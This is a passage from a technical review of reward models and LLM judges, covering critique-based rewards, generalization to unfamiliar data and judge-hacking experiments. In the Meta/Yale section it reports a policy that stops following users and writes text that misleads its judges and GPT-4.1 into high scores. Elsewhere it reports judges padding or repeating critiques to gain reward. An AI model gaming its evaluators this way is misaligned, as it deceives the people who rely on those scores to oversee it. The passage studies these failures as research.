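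A judge's critique may also have little influence on its verdict. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that a judge trained only on outcomes may produce post-hoc rationalizations, which justify a choice already made. The increase in one-sided praise is consistent with this, but these measurements don't test it directly, because they compare critiques with human reasons and don't examine what caused the verdict.

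### Rewarding the critique as well as the verdict

One remedy is to reward good reasons too. Zongqi Wang and colleagues give a correct verdict a bonus if the critique's F1 similarity to the human critique exceeds 0.5. Accuracy fell when they let wrong verdicts earn the bonus as well.

Most preference data have no human critiques. Of the team's 164,062 training pairs, only the 36,255 from HelpSteer3 have them. For the others, a second model called MetaRM predicts the bonus from the prompt, both answers and the judge's critique. MetaRM is a copy of the judge's base model with a scalar head, so the judge's reasoning is graded by the kind of model it was meant to improve on. MetaRM is trained on the rewards computed on HelpSteer3, and its training continues alongside the judge's because a frozen MetaRM became less accurate as the judge's critiques changed.

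MetaRM was necessary because giving the bonus only to pairs with human critiques did worse than giving every pair the plain reward. The team attributes this to conflicting reward signals.

Lai and colleagues use a stricter reward in R-Align. The judge receives 1 only if its verdict is right and another language model confirms that its reasons agree with the reference explanation. Otherwise it receives 0, even for a correct verdict. For the 14B model, spurious correctness on HelpSteer3 was 29.2% with this reward, compared with 46.9% after training on verdicts alone.

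Binghai Wang and colleagues multiply the verdict reward by a score for the judge's reasons, which is higher when those that match human reasons are listed first. *EnGRICH* trains a helper model on 12,000 human critiques to list the points a good critique of each pair should cover. A verifier then marks each point as covered, missing or misstated, and the judge gets a bonus based on these marks. When every sampled verdict for a pair is wrong, the judge also rewrites one of its critiques using the list, without seeing the correct verdict. This can provide a learning signal where GRPO would have none.

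In the papers that proposed them, all four remedies improved accuracy over training on verdicts alone. The averages cover different benchmarks, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Remedy and model | Benchmarks averaged | Verdict reward only | With reward for reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to human critiques, 7B | seven | 61.6% | 63.4% |
| R-Align, 14B | three | 76.4% | 78.0% |
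| Rationale consistency, 14B | two | 76.8% | 82.9% |
| *EnGRICH*, 12B | seven | 67.4% | 70.3% |

(Zongqi Wang and colleagues print an overall score of 64.8% for their 7B judge, but its seven scores average 63.4%. This reduces the gain from 3.2 points to 1.9.)

The first remedy did less well in *EnGRICH*'s tests. Compared with training on verdicts alone, it raised the average from 65.9% to 66.3% with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and lowered it from 67.4% to 67.2% with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. *EnGRICH* promotes a rival method and used different data, but its results show that the gain doesn't carry over to every base model.

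Their ablation gives clearer evidence that rewarding reasons improves them. The bonus reduced the share of the Gemma judge's correct verdicts that had flawed critiques from 25.8% to 17.1%. Binghai Wang and colleagues' training raised rationale consistency from 0.251 to 0.372 on HelpSteer3, but only from 0.239 to 0.253 on creative writing. There, the reward mostly kept consistency from declining, and the judge learned few new reasons that people would give.

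A judge can also exploit a reward given for its reasons. When Zongqi Wang and colleagues rewarded recall alone, the judge listed as many criticisms as possible, which made it more likely to match the human ones. When they rewarded F1, the judge repeated the same criticism late in training, so they changed the grading prompt to give repetitive critiques a score of zero. When Binghai Wang and colleagues rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted them.

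The remedies also take considerable resources. Human critiques cost more to collect than a choice between two answers, which Binghai Wang and colleagues name as the main limit on their method. R-Align can work without human critiques, but Gemini 3 Pro then has to write a reference explanation for every training pair, and a 120-billion-parameter model has to check the judge's reasons throughout training. In the MetaRM setup, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini compares the critiques, and each training step takes 26% longer for the 7B judge and 17% longer for the 32B judge, even when the grading runs in parallel.

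### Policies trained against judges with unsound reasons

Lai and colleagues tested whether the quality of a judge's reasons matters when two judges are nearly equally accurate. They trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, against RRM 32B and against Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by less than a point on all three tests. The judge compared each of the policy's answers with a reference answer from another model. The policy received +1 if the judge preferred its answer and −1 otherwise. Answers that were much too long also received −1.

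The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the policy trained against Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests of general ability, science and mathematics, coding and instruction following. The policy trained against RRM 32B collapsed on those tests, and Lai and colleagues conclude that it had learned to exploit the superficial features that RRM 32B rewarded.

That explanation is plausible, but the two judges also differ in size, base model and training, and this is a single pair of runs. Lai and colleagues trained policies against their own judges, and these make a better comparison because the judges in each column below started from the same model. The figures are the policy's average score on eight tests, which was 53.9 before this training.

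| Training of the judge | Judge from Qwen3-8B | Judge from Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Verdict reward only | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

Training the judge on verdicts alone made almost no difference to the policy, while R-Align improved the policy by about 2 points over that baseline, mostly on tests of general conversation. But with the 8B R-Align judge, the policy's score on a test of precise instruction following fell from 32.0 to 26.9, lower than with either of the other 8B judges.

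Lai and colleagues also report that a judge's fidelity score, the share of pairs with both the right verdict and aligned reasons, predicts the policy's performance far better than accuracy does. This difference depends heavily on one judge, RRM 32B, which was about as accurate as the others but produced a much worse policy. The last two columns give the correlations, calculated from the published scores, for the six judges in the table above.

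| Test of the judge | Accuracy, as reported | Fidelity, as reported | Accuracy, without RRM 32B | Fidelity, without RRM 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 0.37 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| PPE human votes | 0.22 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.92 |

Fidelity still predicts better than accuracy on all three tests, but accuracy no longer looks useless. The remaining differences are uncertain because there are only six judges, from two base models.

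### Reasons that differ from the human's

All these measurements use a human or reference explanation as the standard. If a judge finds a different fault that is just as real, the grader would count a sound critique as flawed.

Zongqi Wang and colleagues tested their measure on 49 critiques that they had labelled by hand. The labels recorded whether a critique correctly identified problems in the answers, not whether it resembled the human critique, so the test does address this objection. Gemini's similarity scores agreed with the labels on 45 of the 49, though with so few critiques the true rate could be anywhere from about 81% to 97%. Scores from GPT-5 mini, which did the grading in training, agreed on 42. When Gemini instead judged directly whether a critique was correct, without seeing the human critique, it agreed with the labels on only 36.

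The scoring rule can also penalize a critique for giving too many reasons. If the human critique names a fatal error, only that error counts as a human argument. A judge that finds the error and adds two other core arguments has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/3, which gives an F1 of 0.5, and its critique counts as flawed. The prompt asks the judge for only a brief summary of its reasons, so a judge might check an answer properly in its reasoning trace but leave the decisive point out of the summary.

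In *R-Align*'s human check of 53 judgments, annotators agreed closely with Gemini 3 Pro, with an F1 of 0.90. But they too compared the judge's reasons with the reference explanation, so the check can't show how often a reason that differed from the reference was valid. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the references and graded against them, and may favour explanations like its own. When tested as a judge, it had the lowest rate of spurious correctness on HelpSteer3, at 5.6%.

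Lai and colleagues acknowledge that several lines of reasoning can support the same verdict. But they argue that most pairs seem to have a recognisable deciding factor, because strong models rarely depart from the reference. The low rates of flawed reasons for GPT-5 and Claude, which are unrelated to Gemini, support this argument. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro had flawed reasons for 12.4% of its correct verdicts on HelpSteer3 in Lai and colleagues' study and 26.1% in the Alibaba study. The absolute rates evidently depend heavily on the grader, the prompt and the rule for a match. Differences between judges within one study are more reliable, especially when they are as large as the one between RRM 32B and GPT-5.

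### When the label itself is wrong

So far this section has assumed that the human choice is correct and only the reasons are in doubt. A wrong label does more direct harm, because training then rewards the wrong verdict and penalizes a judge that reasoned well. A bonus for good reasons can't fix this, since it is given only when the verdict matches the label. R-Align could even make this worse, because for pairs without human comments it prompts Gemini to explain why the labelled answer is better. If the label is wrong, the resulting reference explanation supports the wrong answer.

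If labeling mistakes were random, they would mainly weaken the training signal. With 10% of labels flipped, a correct verdict earns the reward 90% of the time and a wrong one 10%, a difference of 80 percentage points instead of 100. With 30% flipped, the difference is 40 points. But *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that wrong labels are concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts, so a judge could learn to make the same mistake on a whole type of question. The paper puts the share of noisy labels at 6.1% in UltraFeedback and 1.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset.

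The best evidence on how wrong labels affect reinforcement learning comes from mathematics and database queries. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on answers that were all wrong. Its accuracy was 8 to 10% lower than with correct answers, and no better than when the reward only checked the format. When only 10% of the answers were wrong, accuracy still fell by about 1.5%. Earlier studies had suggested that models could learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in one such dataset were correct. They removed these before training their own model.

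They also tested the effect of ordinary human mistakes, finding and correcting errors in 372 of 600 sampled database questions. Models trained on the original version were 5.7 to 12.1% less accurate than those trained on the corrected one. In the mathematics experiments, none of five GRPO variants, including one designed to correct for noisy rewards, made up for wrong answers.

Zhu and Kang leave open-ended tasks to future work, and there seems to be no comparable experiment on judges trained with the agreement reward. For reward models that don't generate text, *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that accuracy declines gradually as training labels are corrupted. A model built on Llama 3.1 8B still scored 75.7% on RewardBench and 62.9% on RM-Bench after half of its training labels were replaced at random. Training a generative judge on the same corrupted pairs would show whether the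 agreement reward is more sensitive to wrong labels than a loss computed directly from scores.

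## Which kind of model does better on unfamiliar data

A reward model that has learned a shortcut still scores well when the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. This may explain part of the disagreement over which kind of model is better. Feng and colleagues, who favour the Bradley-Terry form, tested their models on held-out pairs from the training collections. Most papers that favour generative models report results on separate benchmarks such as RewardBench and RM-Bench. Both groups could be right if scalar models are better at learning the patterns of one collection and generative models generalize better to others.

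Zongqi Wang and colleagues give a plausible reason to expect this, though they did not measure it. They argue that if most preferred answers in a collection are detailed or polite, a Bradley-Terry model learns to reward detail or politeness on every prompt, even where it is irrelevant. In mathematics, they say, such a model struggles to learn whether an answer is correct and relies on how detailed the solution is.

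### A comparison from one Qwen3 model

Lee and colleagues, who developed LatentRM, trained a scalar model and a generative model from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same 43,201 examples. The examples came from five collections covering general requests, mathematics, science and code, safety, and adversarial pairs. They had first tried to remove shortcuts by training small networks to predict the rankings from surface features of the text, such as those a readability tool computes, and discarding the 40% of examples that were easiest to predict this way.

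The table compares the models on held-out examples from the same five collections and on two outside benchmarks. In the combined model, a scalar head takes the generative model's written evaluation as input.

| Model, all from Qwen3 4B | Familiar data (Kendall's τ) | RM-Bench | PPE correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 0.673 | 75.7% | 65.8% |
| Generative, before reinforcement learning | 0.497 | 77.8% | 67.2% |
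| Generative, after reinforcement learning | 0.588 | 81.3% | 64.0% |
| Combined model | 0.706 | 81.7% | 71.9% |
| LatentRM | 0.712 | 82.8% | 72.1% |

On familiar data, with ties excluded, the scalar model ordered about 84% of pairs correctly and the trained generative model about 79%. On RM-Bench the generative model led by 5.6 points, as the argument predicts. On PPE correctness it trailed by 1.8 points and had the lowest score in the table. The scalar model's advantage disappeared on only one of the two outside benchmarks, although Lee and colleagues conclude that it disappears on outside data in general. DeepSeek's Bradley-Terry model also beat its generative model on PPE.

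The second row shows how much of the generative model's performance came from its base model. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen3 already scored higher than the trained scalar model on both outside benchmarks, by 2.1 and 1.4 points. Training then improved it on familiar data and on RM-Bench, but lowered its PPE score by 3.2 points, more than its lead over the scalar model there. A scalar model has no such ability before training, because it learns about preferences only from the training pairs.

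On PPE, the combined model scored almost 8 points higher than the generative model, so written scores seem to lose information on unfamiliar answers as well.

### Mathematics, code and instruction following

The averages hide large differences between subjects:

| Test | Scalar | Generative, untrained | Generative, trained | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, chat | 71.9% | 69.6% | 75.0% | 78.2% |
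| RM-Bench, mathematics | 71.1% | 85.0% | 90.9% | 89.1% |
| RM-Bench, code | 65.0% | 65.5% | 66.4% | 65.9% |
| RM-Bench, safety | 94.8% | 90.9% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| PPE, general knowledge | 71.0% | 75.5% | 73.0% | 80.4% |
| PPE, mathematics | 76.1% | 89.0% | 85.6% | 92.2% |
| PPE, advanced science | 58.4% | 61.7% | 59.1% | 69.3% |
| PPE, code | 59.5% | 56.9% | 50.0% | 61.3% |
| PPE, instruction following | 64.1% | 53.2% | 52.3% | 56.3% |

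Mathematics accounts for most of the generative model's lead on RM-Bench. On the other three categories, the trained generative model averages 78.2% and the scalar model 77.2%. On PPE, the trained generative model is 9.5 points ahead in mathematics, but 9.5 behind in code and almost 12 behind in instruction following. Before training, the generative model already led by 13 to 14 points in mathematics on both benchmarks.

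Mathematics was also the most familiar of these subjects, since 35% of the training examples were mathematical. PPE's instruction-following part tests instructions that a program can check. None of the five collections was devoted to such instructions, yet the scalar model was the best model on that part. So the generative model's advantage doesn't simply grow as the data become less familiar.

The generative model also seems to have failed for different reasons in code and instruction following. In code, training reduced it to chance, but the combined model scored 61.3%, so the written evaluations were still of some use. In instruction following, even the combined model stayed well below the scalar one, probably because the evaluations themselves missed what mattered.

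RM-Bench gives the best support for the argument about surface features. When the right answer had the more attractive style, the scalar model scored 86.7% and the trained generative model 86.2%. When the wrong answer had the more attractive style, the scalar model fell to 61.6% and the trained generative model only to 75.9%. The untrained generative model scored 66.7% on these harder pairs, so reinforcement learning added about 9 points, while the score on the easy pairs hardly changed. The robustness therefore came partly from the training and not only from the base model.

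### Reading the answers together or alone

The scalar model scored each answer alone, while the generative model received all the answers to a prompt together. Lee and colleagues merged PPE's five pairs for each prompt into one list of up to ten answers.

This could give the generative model a large advantage in mathematics. Suppose the list has five right solutions that all end in 12, and five wrong ones that end in 10, 14, 15, 18 and 24. A model can then pick out the right solutions by looking for the most common result, without checking the steps. Answers to coding and instruction-following tasks usually have no final result to count, and the generative model lost its lead on those tasks. That pattern fits this explanation, but Lee and colleagues didn't test it. Testing a generative model that reads one answer at a time would show how much the list helps.

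The length of the list may be another reason why training lowered the scores in all five parts of PPE. No training list had more than eight answers, so a list of ten was itself unfamiliar.

Each model comes from a single training run, so a different random seed could plausibly reverse the 1.8-point gap on PPE, but it would be very unlikely to reverse the 20-point gap in RM-Bench mathematics. The experiment also covers only one base model, which has 4 billion parameters.

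### The pattern in 2024

Mahan and colleagues had reported a stronger version of this contrast before researchers turned to online reinforcement learning. They used 32 votes for each judgment by a generative model. The DPO model that had matched the Bradley-Terry model on held-out UltraFeedback pairs scored 81.9% on RewardBench, ahead of the Bradley-Terry model and of a model that named the better answer without reasoning, which scored 78.9%. (The paper gives the untrained judge's score on RewardBench as 75.2% in one place and 77.8% in another, so the gain from training was either 6.7 or 4.1 points.)

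The contrast was sharper after training on UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, code and logic problems. On held-out pairs from UltraInteract, the Bradley-Terry model scored about 94% and the generative model 90.2%. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, the Bradley-Terry model scored below 50%, which is worse than chance, and the generative model scored 87.2%. The model that gave its verdict without reasoning also scored about 94% on the held-out pairs but dropped to 70.8% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, so giving the verdict as text was evidently not enough to prevent the drop.

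Written reasoning didn't always prevent a loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data either. Mahan and colleagues trained another version on explanations that a model had written after being told the right verdict. Over three rounds of training on UltraInteract, its accuracy on familiar pairs rose from 85.1% to 90.8%, while its score on RewardBench fell from 68.6% to 58.2%. The version trained on its own reasoning reached about the same accuracy on familiar pairs and stayed between 78% and 80% on RewardBench. They suspect that the explanations were too unlike anything the model would write by itself, so on new tasks it reasoned in ways it had not practised. This is an argument for online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from reasoning it has written itself.

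Even the better version of the trained judge scored lower than the untrained judge on the parts of RewardBench that don't test reasoning, with 75.0% compared with 78.0%.

### Later comparisons

*Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) contradicts half of the pattern. The researchers trained a Bradley-Terry model and a generative model from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the same roughly 6,000 pairs from HelpSteer2, and the generative model did better on familiar data too. They first trained the generative model on long reasoning traces from QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, and then with GRPO. HelpSteer3 resembles the training data but is harder and more varied.

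| Model, all from Llama 3.1 8B | HelpSteer2 (familiar) | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained judge | 67.5% | 65.3% | 71.0% | 63.8% |
| Bradley-Terry | 75.6% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 68.3% |
| Generative, warm start only | 74.9% | 71.5% | 85.4% | 75.2% |
| Generative, warm start and GRPO | 81.5% | 73.3% | 86.4% | 75.1% |

Hong and colleagues attribute the Bradley-Terry model's worse performance on familiar data to the small training set. This is consistent with the results of Feng and colleagues, whose Bradley-Terry models did better than their generative models when trained on two to three times as many pairs per task. But Feng and colleagues' generative models also lacked a warm start, which could equally explain the difference between the studies. The size of the generative model's lead in Hong and colleagues' experiment is uncertain. The published percentages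 fit a validation set of 352 pairs, so the 6-point lead amounts to about 21 pairs, and the lead was only 1.7 points in a second version of the experiment that used graded preferences.

The third row is more informative about what reinforcement learning does. The warm start alone put the generative model about 7 points ahead of the Bradley-Terry model on both RewardBench and RM-Bench. GRPO then added 6.7 points on familiar data, 0.9 on RewardBench and nothing on RM-Bench. It did shorten the average trace on RM-Bench from about 3,200 tokens to 1,800. Nearly all of the advantage on outside benchmarks therefore came from the warm start, in which the model learned to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, which had no warm start, much of the advantage came from the base model.

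*RM-OPD* (2026) also found no benefit from reinforcement learning outside the training subjects. A generative model trained on a mixture of three domains scored 58.1% on ordinary chat pairs from RM-Bench, compared with 59.4% for its base model before this training. The difference amounts to about 5 of the 387 comparisons, so training probably had little effect on how well the model judges chat.

*RRC* (2026) trained generative and scalar reward models from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on the same preference data and found the generative one significantly better at ranking answers. But Feng and colleagues, using the same Llama model, found that GRPO did worse than the Bradley-Terry loss. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared judges that reason with judges that only name the winner. The reasoning judges, trained with GRPO, were more accurate on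 familiar pairs of stories at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but often gave worse guidance once a policy in training began to produce new kinds of text. This comparison did not include scalar models, but it is evidence against the idea that reasoning helps mainly on unfamiliar data.

Related tasks offer some support for that idea. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) studies critics, models that predict how likely an unfinished solution is to succeed. A generative critic made slightly smaller errors than a scalar one on problems like those in training. On harder competition problems, its squared error was less than half the scalar critic's.

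*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tested how well models tell faithful translations into formal logic from faulty ones, measured by the chance that a model rates a faithful translation above a faulty one. The best generative model scored 0.961 on the familiar style of logic and 0.830 on an unfamiliar one, FOLIO, where the better of two scalar models scored 0.774. A simpler generative version did almost as well on the familiar style, at 0.956, but dropped to 0.595 on FOLIO, well below that scalar model, so the details of training mattered as much as the kind of model.

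### New wording and new subjects

Data can be unfamiliar because it expresses the same content in different words or because its subject is new. Razin, Lin and colleagues tested the two cases separately in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025). They compared scalar models with implicit reward models, which score an answer by how much more probable it is under the trained language model than under a reference model. They trained both kinds on the same data, with the same Bradley-Terry loss, from the same six base models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

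The scalar models did better on paraphrased or translated answers from the training collection's test set. The implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, which were new subjects. Razin and colleagues attribute the first result to how each score is computed. A scalar head computes its score from the hidden state, which can be similar for two wordings of the same answer. An implicit model's score depends on the probabilities of the exact words, so learning to favour one wording may not raise the score of another.

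Implicit models don't write judgments, so these results don't transfer directly to generative models. But Razin and colleagues also tested a simple generative model that uses the probability of "Yes" as its score, without reasoning first, and found that it behaved much like the scalar models. This finding and the drop that Mahan and colleagues saw in their model without reasoning suggest that any advantage on new subjects comes from the reasoning and not from the form of the verdict.

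RewardBench, RM-Bench and PPE can't be used to separate the two kinds of unfamiliarity, because their prompts, their subjects and the models that wrote their answers differ from those in the training data at once. Paraphrasing and translating the held-out answers in Lee and colleagues' experiment would show whether the scalar model's lead on familiar data depends on familiar wording.

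## What happens when the models are used to train a policy

A policy in training can produce answers that are unfamiliar to the reward model. A benchmark tests the reward model on answers collected beforehand, but the policy keeps changing its answers to raise the reward. Suppose a reward model is right about every kind of answer except one, and only one benchmark pair in 1,000 contains that kind. The reward model scores 99.9% on the benchmark. But if it overrates those answers, training makes them more common, and the policy may end up writing little else. This may partly explain why two reward models of nearly equal accuracy produced such different policies in Lai and colleagues' experiment.

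Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the effect on school mathematics, where a program can check the policy's answers. A language model judged whether each solution's result was right without access to the correct answer, and the policy's reward came from the model's probability of answering "Yes". The judges were instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models that answered immediately and had not been trained as reward models. Wang set each judge's threshold so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers at the start of training. The policy had 1.5 billion parameters and solved 61% of held-out problems before this training.

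| Source of the reward | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B judge | 56% | 98% | 43% |
| 3B judge | 36% | 78% | 59% |
| 7B judge | 22% | 54% | 61% |
| The correct answers | – | – | 65% |

The last row shows that the policy still had something to learn, but it didn't learn it from the judges. The 7B judge accepted one solution that correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. Larger judges accepted fewer wrong answers, but size wasn't the only factor. In runs with a smaller policy, three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each from a different model family, were accepting 47%, 76% and 89% of wrong answers by the end of training.

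### Judges with and without reasoning

None of those judges reasoned before answering. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale tested whether reasoning makes a judge harder to exploit in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026). They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the reference judge in place of human annotators. It scored answers from 0 to 9, and they used those scores as labels to train smaller judges from Qwen3 models. They then trained policies against the smaller judges and used the reference judge to grade those policies.

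The non-reasoning judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, learned by supervised training to output the score immediately. Unlike Bradley-Terry models, they kept the word-predicting layer and learned from scores for single answers instead of from pairs. In policy training they still behaved much like scalar models, because the reward was the probability-weighted average of the ten possible scores.

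The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning traces and scores. They were then trained with GRPO, using a reward that increased as their scores got closer to the reference scores. GRPO mainly improved the format, reducing the share of malformed outputs, such as text that never stopped, from 5–10% to less than 1%.

Liu and colleagues then trained three policies, one of them Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for up to 1,200 steps. Most policies trained against non-reasoning judges eventually earned the top score of 9 from those judges, while their scores from the reference judge rose at first and then fell badly. A larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A penalty for drifting from the original policy, which the team tried at four strengths with the 14B judge, also failed to prevent it. For policies trained against 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the reference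 judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster.

The late rise occurred because the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge had stopped doing what users asked and instead wrote text that misled the judge about what a good answer would be. The researchers found this in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. These outputs also misled the reference judge, even though its prompt warned against them and the researchers rewrote the prompt several times to counter them.

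The same outputs also misled GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark that uses it to compare answers. In creative writing, the Llama policy scored 89.6%, just above DeepSeek-R1. (It managed only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard technical prompts. The other two policies did not do as well on this benchmark.)

The success of the reasoning judges is therefore hard to interpret. They had learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b, so gpt-oss-120b was likely to overrate the same outputs they did. A high score from the reference judge could reflect a better answer or a shared weakness, and in the case the researchers examined most closely it reflected a shared weakness. For a developer, this may even be worse than a policy that exploits a non-reasoning judge, because a stronger judge can catch that exploitation and the developer can go back to an earlier version. Here the stronger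 judge also gave the outputs high scores, and the researchers found the problem only by reading them.

The experiment clearly shows that agreement on a fixed test set poorly predicts what a policy will do. The table gives each judge's agreement with the reference judge, where 100 is perfect and 0 is chance, and the reference judge's rating of the policies by the end of training.

| Judge | Agreement | Reference judge's final scores for the policies |
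|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with criteria written by the reference judge | 89.7 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | low |
| 4B, reasoning, warm start and reinforcement learning | 85.9 | high |
| 8B, reasoning, warm start and reinforcement learning | 89.3 | high |

The two judges trained by reinforcement learning alone are the most similar to J1 and the Reward Reasoning Models. Policies exploited them much as they exploited the judges that didn't reason, so writing a trace first evidently doesn't protect a judge by itself. The 4B judges with and without a warm start differed by less than a point in agreement, yet the policies trained against them turned out very differently. The warm start supplied the reference judge's way of reasoning, which a developer who relies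 on human choices would not have.

### LatentRM's policies

Lee and colleagues trained a Qwen3 policy with 4 billion parameters for 100 steps against each of their reward models, including a true scalar model. Another language model, Qwen3.7-plus, then compared the resulting policies on 200 prompts from each of five collections, with a correction for its bias toward longer answers. The policy trained with LatentRM won 58.5% of comparisons against the scalar-trained policy, 51.5% against the generative-trained policy and 56.9% against the untrained policy.

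These figures suggest that the generative-trained policy was better than the scalar-trained one, but Lee and colleagues never compared the two directly. The Bradley-Terry model gives an estimate. LatentRM's policy had odds of 0.585/0.415 = 1.41 against the scalar-trained policy and 0.515/0.485 = 1.06 against the generative-trained one. The ratio of these odds, 1.33, corresponds to a 57% win rate for the generative-trained policy over the scalar-trained one. With about 1,000 comparisons per pairing, sampling error alone leaves a range of roughly 53 to 61%. The estimate also assumes that the judge's preferences are consistent across pairings, but a judge can prefer one policy to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

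By the same calculation, the generative-trained policy would beat the untrained one about 55% of the time, and the scalar-trained policy would do so about 48% of the time. Lee and colleagues conclude that the scalar-trained policy had overoptimised its reward, because it did worse against LatentRM's policy than the untrained policy did. That 1.6-point difference is within sampling error, so the safer conclusion is that training against the scalar model brought no visible improvement.

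Each policy comes from a single run, and 100 steps may be too few to show how either kind of reward model fails. In the Meta and Yale experiment, scores for policies trained with reasoning judges rose sharply only after 700 steps. The final grader is again a language model, which the policies could have misled, although LatentRM's policy wrote the shortest answers of all the trained policies.

### What each judgment costs

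A reasoning judge uses more compute when its traces are longer. In the Meta and Yale experiment, Liu and colleagues varied trace length by training 8B judges on traces that the reference judge had written at low, medium and high effort.

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens per judgment | Agreement with the reference judge |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 79.9 |
| Medium | 200 | 86.0 |
| High | 982 | 89.3 |

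Policies exploited the low-effort judge more severely than the medium-effort one, and the reference judge rated policies trained with either, on average, lower than those trained with the high-effort judge. Shorter traces therefore save computation but weaken the reward. At high effort, the judge needed as much hardware as the policy. The team reserved 32 A100 processors for each, and a full run took about 120 hours, or 3,840 processor-hours for judging alone.

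Pairwise judging multiplies the compute needed to score answers. Comparing every pair in a GRPO group of n answers takes n(n − 1)/2 judgments, which is 28 for a group of 8 and 120 for a group of 16. Judging each pair in both orders doubles these numbers. For a training step with 128 prompts and 8 answers to each, a scalar model needs 1,024 passes, while a pairwise judge needs 3,584 judgments with one order per pair. At 1,000 tokens per judgment, the judge has to generate about 3.6 million tokens before each policy update.

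Liu and colleagues found that training with a pairwise judge took about six times as long as training with a pointwise one on the same hardware, so they kept that part of the study small. A policy trained with the pairwise reasoning judge scored 86.2% on Arena-Hard's technical prompts, almost as high as OpenAI's o3. As in the rest of the study, the policy achieved this by producing outputs that misled the grader.

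### Turning verdicts into rewards

GRPO needs a numerical reward for every answer, but a pairwise judge only picks the better of two answers. The usual solution is to use the judge's probability that an answer beats a reference answer as the reward. This works when the judge gives its verdict immediately. When the judge reasons first, the reasoning usually determines the verdict, so the probability is close to 0 or 1. If all eight answers to a prompt beat the reference answer, they all get a reward near 1, and the remaining differences are mostly noise.

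*RRC* proposes counting wins instead. In its first version, the judge compares all the sampled answers with each other, and each answer's reward is the number of others it beats. In the second, the judge compares each sampled answer with a fixed set of "anchor" answers that a reference policy wrote, and the reward is the number of anchors it beats. The judge can also vote several times on each pair. If the votes form a circle (A beats B, B beats C and C beats A), a sorting step drops the least-supported verdicts.

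The experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy with reward models of the same size, all trained on the 40,500 pairs in HelpSteer3. Language models grade the responses in AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench, while MATH-500 has checkable answers. The average includes two more tests.

| Reward for the policy | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MATH-500 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 27.4 | 46.6 | 38.8 | 34.9 |
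| Scalar score | 33.2 | 49.8 | 42.0 | 37.0 |
| Generative, probability of the verdict | 35.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 | 36.9 |
| Generative, wins among the samples | 38.7 | 56.6 | 46.4 | 41.2 |
| Generative, wins against anchors | 39.4 | 58.1 | 47.8 | 42.3 |
| Generative, wins against anchors, 8 votes | 41.3 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 43.6 |

The generative model was no more useful than the scalar one with the usual conversion, but with win counts it was about 4 to 5 points better on average before any voting. The improvement on MATH-500 matters most, because misleading text can't raise a score that depends on the final answer. A poor conversion may therefore explain why some generative models that do well on benchmarks are disappointing as rewards.

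Two things limit the comparison with the scalar model. First, the generative model was trained to imitate the annotators' written comments, which the scalar model was not trained on. This training used no reinforcement learning, so the results don't test the agreement reward. Second, a developer can also turn scalar scores into win counts by ranking the eight answers, without running the model again. None of the baselines in the table does this, so part of the gain could come from ranking and not from the generative judge.

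Win counts also don't reflect how much better one answer is than another. Eight answers in a strict order get rewards from 7 down to 0 in even steps, even if two of them are nearly identical. Anchors reduce this problem because two nearly identical answers will beat about the same number of anchors.

The anchors in *RRC* save few comparisons at ordinary group sizes, although the paper presents them as a way to do so. With m sampled answers and k anchors, the judge makes m × k comparisons instead of the m(m − 1)/2 needed to compare all pairs. With eight anchors, one of the numbers the paper recommends, a group of 8 answers takes 64 comparisons instead of 28, and the method reduces the count only when a group has more than 17 answers.

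### Pointwise judges trained from pairs

A pointwise judge avoids both problems, since it writes a score for each answer and needs only n judgments for n answers. But it is hard to train from data that record only which of two answers people preferred. Under the plain pointwise agreement reward, a good trace can go unrewarded because the other answer's trace gave that answer too high a score.

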